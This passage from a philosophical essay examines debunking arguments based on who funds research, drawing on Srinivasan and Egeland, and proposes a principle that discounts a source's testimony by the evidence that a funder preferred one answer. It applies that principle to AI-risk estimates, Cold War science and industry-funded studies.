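Philosophers disagree about the second premise. Srinivasan suspects that whether someone accepts it depends strongly on whether they studied philosophy at Oxford in the early twenty-first century. If so, people who accept the premise could easily have rejected it, and by the argument's own standard they should abandon it. Some defenders of the argument reply that their premises come from good scientific practice. Srinivasan answers that scientific practice may support a general respect for reliable methods, but nobody in the history of science has tested anything as specific as these premises.

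The words "similar method" are harder to apply. In one of Srinivasan's examples, Charlotte sees a red book on a laboratory table, and her teacher tells her that a red light is making everything on the table look red. It is obvious which method has failed in her case, but much less obvious in Good's. We could accurately describe his method as forming opinions while working for a defence institute, which sounds unreliable, or as reasoning from premises about who designs machines, which does not.

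The crude principle about military money would defeat itself in this way only if military money had helped to produce it, and most people who hold it have never had a defence contract. Its problem is that it would discredit too much. The self-defeat objection applies to the broader idea behind it, that a belief is suspect whenever its holder's circumstances explain it, because the circumstances of people who hold that idea presumably explain why they hold it.

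A debunking argument that defeats itself can still threaten the belief it targets. Srinivasan stresses that such an argument can have a true conclusion, and that the sceptic doesn't need to believe its premises. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus used premises his opponents already accepted to show that their views were unstable. Critics of AI-risk arguments can use a parity argument too. If people who fear AI would dismiss a reassuring study because Meta paid for it, a critic can apply their rule to a study that Coefficient Giving paid for, without endorsing the rule.

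One possible way out is to accept that knowledge often depends on luck. Egeland imagines a world in which everyone wears colour-inverting lenses from infancy, but one person's faulty lenses invert colours twice. That person sees colours correctly by luck, but his beliefs about them are still justified. Similarly, a student might come across a sound argument only because a donor paid for the course. Srinivasan has some sympathy for accounts of knowledge that tolerate this kind of luck, but also some apprehension about them. Such accounts are weak in a public dispute because everyone can claim to be the lucky one.

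Another of Srinivasan's examples has the same weakness. In it, you discover that Robert, a friend whose judgement you respect, thinks homosexuality is immoral. She thinks you should conclude that his judgement is impaired on this question, even though your only evidence of the impairment is that he is wrong. That seems right about Robert, but if both sides of the dispute about AI reason this way, neither will help someone who is undecided.

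### A narrower principle

A critic of AI-risk funding can escape the problem by no longer looking for a general rule about origins. Egeland argues that whether a debunking argument succeeds depends on the particular causal story behind it. Srinivasan is right that no laboratory has tested her opponents' premises, but Oostrom's comparison of drug trials seriously tested one such story, that sponsorship makes the sponsor's product look better. The comparison also helps with the problem of describing the method, because it identifies a particular kind of sponsorship associated with exaggerated results.

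A critic could then adopt a principle like this one:

> When you have to take a source's word for something, its word deserves less trust the more evidence you have that a funder preferred one answer and could reward people for giving it.

The test gives different results for different critics' histories, as it should. It gives no reason to discount Dreyfus's account of the chess programs, because readers can look up the games and nobody has shown that RAND wanted them to go badly. Starr's judgement of how much risk people should accept from reactors deserves some discount. So does an academic's assurance that a company's product is fair, if the company pays for her research and decides whether to renew the funding. A grantee's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI also deserves a discount, to the extent that the donor prefers high estimates. The size of each discount depends on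 how much evidence there is about the funder.

The principle requires evidence but not proof, which would be too much to demand because funders who corrupt research rarely admit it in writing. Bethe and Garwin's readers, for example, knew nothing of their contracts. Evidence can be a concealed payment, a pattern of cancelled grants or a refusal to disclose who was turned down. When there is only a suspicion, the discount should be small, and it should be the same for a Cold War strategist, an AI safety researcher and a professor of critical theory whose funders are equally obscure.

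The principle can also survive its own test. A critic may believe it because of the university she attended, and a foundation that dislikes AI companies may be paying her salary. But anyone can check the comparisons of drug trials that support it, so no one has to take her word for it.
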